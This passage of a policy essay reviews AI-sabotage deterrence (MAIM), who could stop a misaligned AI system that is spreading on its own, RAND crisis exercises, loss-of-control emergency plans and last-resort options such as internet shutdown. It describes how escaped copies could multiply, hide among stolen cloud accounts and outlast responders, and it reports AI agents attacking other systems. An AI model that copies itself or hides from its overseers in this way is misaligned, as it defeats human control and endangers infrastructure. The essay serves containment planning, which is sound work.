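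*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a writer who had earlier criticised MAIM with two RAND colleagues, calls the idea useful but says its basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This seems right about a threat to stop a whole national effort, but less convincing about covert attacks, which could delay one company at much lower risk.

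Governments seem much more willing to attack another country's project when they have less to fear from retaliation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. Governments have tended to hold back against more powerful rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

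Attacks have also had disappointing results. Iraq continued its nuclear weapons work in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a precedent, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in Iran, which soon replaced them.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a project seemed about to endanger their survival, so it is sensible to turn this impulse into a stable form of deterrence. If states would react this way, agreed warnings and remote data centres are worth having even if MAIM turns out to be unstable. But the argument doesn't show that sabotage would work, which is what the objections about timing and dispersal mostly concern.

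This impulse depends on what governments believe. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies the argument's first premise as the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also starts its reconstruction of MAIM with a claim about what China will expect. So far Chinese leaders have not spoken as if an American company were about to make their country powerless. They may be hiding their fear, but if they don't hold this belief, their estimate of L is too low for deterrence to work.

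MAIM could also make misalignment more likely. A builder that fears sabotage may hurry to finish and let fewer outsiders see its work. An attacker who secretly corrupts a model's training might leave it with a fault that the developers never find. The threat of sabotage gives other governments a way to respond to a dangerous project, but it may also strengthen the case that the first builder would be misaligned and unregulated.

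### A system already acting on its own

Once a misaligned system is breaking into computers or copying itself, officials no longer have to guess whether it might become dangerous, but they do have to find where it is running. The people best placed to stop it are listed below, roughly in order.

| Who | What they can do | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop its own copies and withdraw their access to other systems | It may not notice, may refuse, or may not control every copy |
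| The host of the computers | Switch off the machines or close the account | It may not know which customer's work is the problem |
| Network operators | Block the system's traffic or isolate part of a network | The copies keep running and may find other routes |
| National authorities | Order companies to act, cut power and warn the public | They may lack legal authority, and their orders stop at the border |
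| Other states | Do the same in their own territory | They may distrust the warning or suspect an attack |

If the developer knows what is happening, it can act within minutes and do little damage to anyone else. But OpenAI took about a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Responders further down the table can reach more computers, but they are more likely to interrupt hospitals, banks and other users unconnected to the system.

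Hosts are especially important because a frontier model needs powerful servers to run. An escaped copy couldn't hide on a home computer unless it used a much weaker model. Most suitable machines are in data centres whose owners can inspect them or turn them off, though a system using many stolen customer accounts would be hard to distinguish from legitimate work. As models come to need less computing power, an escaped copy will be able to hide in more places.

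Delay makes every response harder. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days. A shortage of suitable machines would eventually stop this growth, but by then the responders would have many more copies to find.

If a private company refuses to shut its system down, the others in the table can still act against it. They have less chance of stopping a state project, because the government may own the data centre and the network, and the national authorities work for it. In practice, only other governments could then intervene without the builder's consent, and against a nuclear power they would again face the problem of C.

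#### What officials wanted in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025. About 50 people played the president's senior national-security advisers in a crisis. Roughly a third were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts.

A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking control of factories.

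The players wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but to work with China to secure networks everywhere if a rogue AI had done it. They couldn't do both. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and protecting military communications.

The players thought the US government was poor at shutting down robots and other connected machines, and didn't know which ones it should shut down first. The government would need help from the companies, some of which are abroad, that make and run these machines. It would also need AI companies' experts to analyse the agents, and information from the owners of affected networks. In one exercise, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so officials might not be able to trust their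 phones. Some players wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

All four groups wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The incident channel announced in September 2026 could serve this purpose if both governments use it.

The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would find missing in such a crisis. They don't show which responses would work, because the organisers decided how far the agents had spread. They also cover only systems that attack openly, and a system that waited might give officials no reason to meet.

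#### Plans for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that there is no clear threshold for treating a loss of control as an emergency. Governments and companies don't agree on which abilities are dangerous or which warning signs matter most. Detection relies heavily on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources.

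Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition and consider requiring companies to report incidents. Developers would write rules for whom to alert and when, practise them regularly, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Practice seems particularly valuable because it costs little and doesn't require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. A company could test whether it can stop every copy of a model and how long that takes.

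Other researchers have begun to work out what a plan should contain. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that people have written a lot about preventing loss of control and very little about what to do afterwards. His framework separates response (containing the system, then neutralising it) from resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident does less harm). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control. This is useful because officials shouldn't disconnect a country's data centres when a model ignores an instruction for an hour.

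*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) considers how China could put Xi's call for AI emergency measures into practice. It finds that the preventive stages of China's emergency system are much like the safety policies of frontier developers, which test for dangerous abilities and plan in advance what to do at each level. A plan with fixed levels would also help foreign governments, who could learn beforehand what China would do at each one.

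More than two dozen U.S. House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to ask its contacts in industry and intelligence what happened and advise Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. This may help Congress understand the incident, but the caucus can't order anyone to shut the system down.

#### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if an AI had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer expects none of them to be reliable.

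| Option | How it might help | Why it might fail | Damage it could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics and power grids that the AI needs | Buildings shield many computers, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate easily | The internet has too many operators and alternative routes, and existing copies keep running | Severe disruption of finance, infrastructure, public safety and the military |
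| Releasing other AI tools | They compete with the AI for computing power or remove it from infected machines | They may be too weak, and nobody has developed them for this purpose | The tools may themselves escape control |

Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike. Vermeer adds that the explosions would make sense only if they hurt the AI more than they hurt humanity's ability to fight it. If the AI had protected backups, people would have destroyed their own power grid and communications for nothing. In the earlier inequality, C is enormous, and q is unknown because nobody can measure the explosions' effect without setting them off.

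Shutting down the internet is less destructive, but it would also hamper the people trying to remove the AI. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Partial measures would hinder people more than they would hinder a capable AI, since some of the systems they would disable exist mainly to make the internet easier for humans to use.

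He thinks AI tools are more promising, though still speculative. Their operators could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a tool independent enough to beat a rogue AI may be too independent to control. A developer that couldn't align the first system would also have little reason to trust a second one.

Vermeer chose these options because they could work worldwide without other countries' help, so he left out more local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. He concludes that prevention is essential and that governments should coordinate before a crisis, which would allow many smaller responses instead of one drastic act. Turning off some data centres would do far less harm than any of the three options, but officials would need to know which ones to turn off and have working arrangements with their owners, including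 those in other countries.
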